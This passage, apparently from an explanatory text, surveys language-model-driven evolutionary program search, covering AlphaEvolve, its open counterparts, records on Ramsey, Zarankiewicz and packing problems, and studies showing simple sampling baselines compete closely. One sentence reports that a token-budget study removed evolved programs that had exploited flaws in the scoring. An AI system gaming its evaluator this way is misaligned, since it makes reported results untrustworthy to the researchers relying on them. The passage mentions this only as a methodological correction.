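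The result also depended heavily on what the designers counted as new. Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' finishing points, each just two coordinates. If they had compared every turn of the robots' wheels, nearly every robot would have been novel, so novelty would have given little guidance. A better objective could also have helped, such as distance measured along the corridors, which falls steadily on the way to the exit, but a designer has to solve the maze to calculate it. The result is therefore strong evidence against one natural objective in one maze, but weaker evidence for ignoring objectives elsewhere.

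A later method, MAP-Elites, uses both novelty and the objective. It divides the options into cells by their features, such as a program's length and running time, and keeps the highest-scoring option in each cell. A low-scoring option survives if it is the best in its cell, and it may later lead to a better one.

### Evolving programs with language models

A random flip is a reasonable way to alter a string of parcels, but a random change to a computer program usually stops it from running. Language models made program evolution far more practical because they can propose changes that make sense. The basic loop has four steps:

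1. Choose a program from the population, favoring high scores.
2. Show it to a language model and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new program and score its output.
4. Add it to the population, and repeat.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, established the approach. It evolved one short function inside a program that people had written, and found new mathematical constructions. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), one of its results took two million candidate programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing.

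DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and could rewrite much larger pieces of code. *The Little Scientist* reports that it matched or beat the best known solutions on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set new records on about 20%. DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so others have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how these systems adapt the parts of a genetic algorithm. To refine good programs, CodeEvolve selects a parent with a probability inversely proportional to its rank. With four programs, the best has a 48% chance and the others have 24%, 16% and 12%. The model then edits the parent using several other programs as inspiration, because cutting two programs in half and joining the pieces would rarely work. Several populations evolve separately on "islands"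 and occasionally exchange good programs. Each island also keeps a MAP-Elites archive.

CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Under equal conditions, it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that also evolves its own selection rule, and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven mathematical tasks within 100 iterations. Comparisons with AlphaEvolve are hard to interpret because its budget for these problems is not public.

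### A result from AlphaEvolve and one from OpenEvolve

Any large enough group of people must contain either four who all know one another or 20 who are all strangers to one another. The smallest size that guarantees this is the Ramsey number R(4, 20), which nobody has determined. Finding one group that contains neither proves that R(4, 20) is larger than the size of that group.

*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bound on R(4, 20) from 234 to 237, one of nine Ramsey bounds it improved. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for networks, rather than the networks themselves, starting with a program that returned an empty network. The successful program for R(4, 20) starts with people arranged in a circle, where the distance between two people alone determines whether they know each other.

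The largest valid network on record had 233 people. A program that produced a valid network of 232 people scored 232, one that matched the record scored 466, and one that beat it by one person scored 936. If the network contained a forbidden pattern, the program scored −1. Each program also returned a second, larger network that could have flaws, and earned up to half a point if it had few of them. This bonus let selection distinguish between programs stuck at the same size, whereas the Royal Road's scoring could not distinguish between unfinished blocks.

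A valid network is easy to check, but it doesn't show how much larger one could be. In August 2026, *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026) raised the lower bound by another 15. Proving an *upper* bound is a different task, as Nagda and colleagues point out, because it means showing that no larger network avoids both patterns, which no example can do.

A heuristic search can find a solution that is known to be the best possible if the solution matches a proven upper bound. Suppose we color squares black in a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, without letting any three rows and three columns cross at nine black squares. The largest possible number of black squares is called a Zarankiewicz number, and earlier work had shown that for this grid it is at most 116. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve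 to find a grid with exactly 116 black squares, which shows that 116 is the maximum.

They settled three grid sizes this way, at a cost of $15 to $30 each. They also ran the system on seven sizes where the best result was already known, and it matched that result in only four. For the 41 other open sizes they studied, the best grids found fell short of the upper bounds, and nobody yet knows whether better grids exist or the bounds are too high.

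### Two simple baselines

These discoveries show that the whole process works, but not which parts of it are necessary. As with the Royal Road, that takes a comparison with something simpler. In February 2026, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two baselines against purpose-built systems:

- Independent sampling gives the language model the same request again and again, runs every program it writes, and keeps the best. No program influences any other.
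- Sequential conditioned sampling asks for a batch of programs, then picks a few at random from those that ran without errors and includes them in the next request. After several batches it may start again from nothing.

For the mathematical problems, the method ran ten sequential batches of 20 programs before restarting. Each new request included three earlier programs with their scores. The method did not favor high-scoring programs until it chose the best one at the end, so it lacks the selection step that defines a genetic algorithm.

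The table shows how often each baseline matched or beat a specialized system under the same limit. AIDE is a system designed for machine-learning competitions.

| Task | Specialized system | Limit | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Heuristics for hard optimization problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
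| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours each | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In a fourth setting, the systems designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve performed about equally well, but neither found a procedure as good as asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer. The cause was the optimizer's curse. Each system tested its procedures on 90 noisy trials and chose the one with the highest score, which luck had inflated, and the accuracy of the chosen procedures dropped by more than 10 percentage points on new questions. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising procedures before choosing, independent sampling found one about as good as a vote among ten answers.

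In every setting, at least one baseline matched or beat the specialized system. But ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, and the budgets were small. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve, probably with far more computing, had reached 593. The sequential method did better than independent sampling on most measures, which suggests that seeing earlier programs helps even without selection.

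### The choice of search space

Gideoni and colleagues found that the set of options mattered more than how a system searched it. Their clearest case is a problem in Fourier analysis, where the aim is to make an upper bound as low as possible. Each candidate is a function, with four terms in the usual version. Every method they tried, simple or complex, lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and no further.

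They then allowed functions with eight terms, and rescaled the terms to reduce rounding errors. With the same budget, every method reached a bound of 0.3482. The wider option set lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. When packing 26 circles into a square, they narrowed the option set by allowing no circle a radius above 0.1. All the methods then stopped at a total radius of 2.514, although about 2.636 is possible.

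Simon pointed out this gap between the options an agent considers and those open to it. In these systems, people usually formulate the problem, and the evolving programs cannot change that formulation.

The prompt also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. It reached the best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain description. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the same hints to the two baselines, the baselines' results got slightly worse. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt may therefore measure the effect of the hints instead of the search.

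### What counts as an equal budget

Even a fair comparison depends on how researchers measure effort and how often they repeat the search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last when they compared single runs but first when they compared the best of each system's 40 runs. Many papers report one to three runs.

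A month later, the same team redid the calculation in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary system shows the model the current program and some earlier ones, so each request is long. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), generating a new program this way takes about six times as many tokens as drawing an independent sample. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

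The team gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution's lead was then 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task, including one where independent sampling was very slightly ahead. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. This problem asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and small edits to a good program kept improving it. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended, so its advantage may be greater with a larger budget.

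Random-mutation hill climbing, the method that won on the Royal Road, falls between independent sampling and a full population. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) uses a similar method, which keeps only the best program found so far and asks a model for hundreds of edits to it at a time. The best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as well, so ties are accepted, as in random-mutation hill climbing.

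On circle packing, hill sampling reached a total radius of 2.635983 in under five hours, against AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. This beat the previous record among published methods by less than a hundred-millionth. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, it scored lower than AlphaEvolve, 1.110 against 1.158. With the same number of requests to the model, hill sampling also did better on circle packing than a method that evolved the model itself. That method tested 64 randomly altered copies of the model and shifted the original toward those that scored best. Beck and colleagues tried adding ways to keep the programs varied and to combine them, but found these unnecessary. Their comparison with AlphaEvolve is less controlled, because it uses AlphaEvolve's published scores instead of a new run at equal cost. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a similarly simple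 system, a single script with no database of programs, and its title claims ten packing records for $28.

### When evolutionary search is the better tool

The first requirement for using a genetic algorithm is that candidates can be scored quickly. The genetic algorithm on the Royal Road needed about 61,000 evaluations, which would take 17 hours at one second each but 168 years if each were a day-long experiment. An agent that can run only a few dozen evaluations should usually choose each one using a model of how scores vary across the options.

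Evolutionary search also makes more sense when there is no better guide to improving the score, such as a gradient. A gradient shows which small changes to an option's numbers would raise the score fastest. If an option consists of a million numbers and the score varies smoothly, one gradient shows how to adjust all of them at once, whereas a mutation yields a single score for a random change. Designers therefore normally train neural networks with gradients. Evolution suits choices that don't vary smoothly, such as which algorithm to use or how to arrange its steps. Many evolved programs combine the two methods. For example, EvoX's program for one problem about functions makes the discrete choices, then uses gradients to adjust the numbers.

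An exact solver has an advantage when there is a useful bound, because it can discard whole groups of options without scoring them. Even so, the results can be close, as in the problem of packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) lists the shortest side length each approach has found for the larger hexagon.

| Approach | Side of the outer hexagon |
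|---|---|
| People | 3.9434 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 |
| General-purpose optimization solvers | 3.9249 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 |

The solvers beat AlphaEvolve without evolution. ImprovEvolve then evolved the parts of a classical search, instead of a complete program, and beat the solvers by 0.0004. One part makes a starting arrangement, another improves it, and a third perturbs it so the search can continue when it gets stuck. The program it evolved for 11 hexagons also set records for 12, 15 and 16.

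*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) reports that general solvers can now often prove an optimum, or at least give a meaningful bound, on types of problem that recently seemed far too hard for them. A designer who can write the problem as equations should therefore try a solver before building an evolutionary system. Evolutionary search can find a good candidate, but if the user needs proof that it is optimal, as with the shortest walk to the Korean bars, another method has to provide the bound.

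Plain sampling is better when a fresh attempt is nearly as good as an edited one, because each attempt takes less computation and many computers can make attempts at once without waiting for one another. In Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical tests, the baselines took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

To decide whether to use evolutionary search, a designer can first spend part of the budget on independent samples. In the token comparison, the final doubling of the number of samples improved the best circle packing by 0.00% and the best Heilbronn arrangement by 1.37%, so sampling had nearly stopped helping on both problems. Editing good programs still helped a great deal on Heilbronn but very little on circle packing. If the sampled results level off above the designer's aspiration level, the search can stop there. If they level off below it, the designer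 can try editing the best sample, starting with a single program and adding a population only if the edits stop producing improvements.
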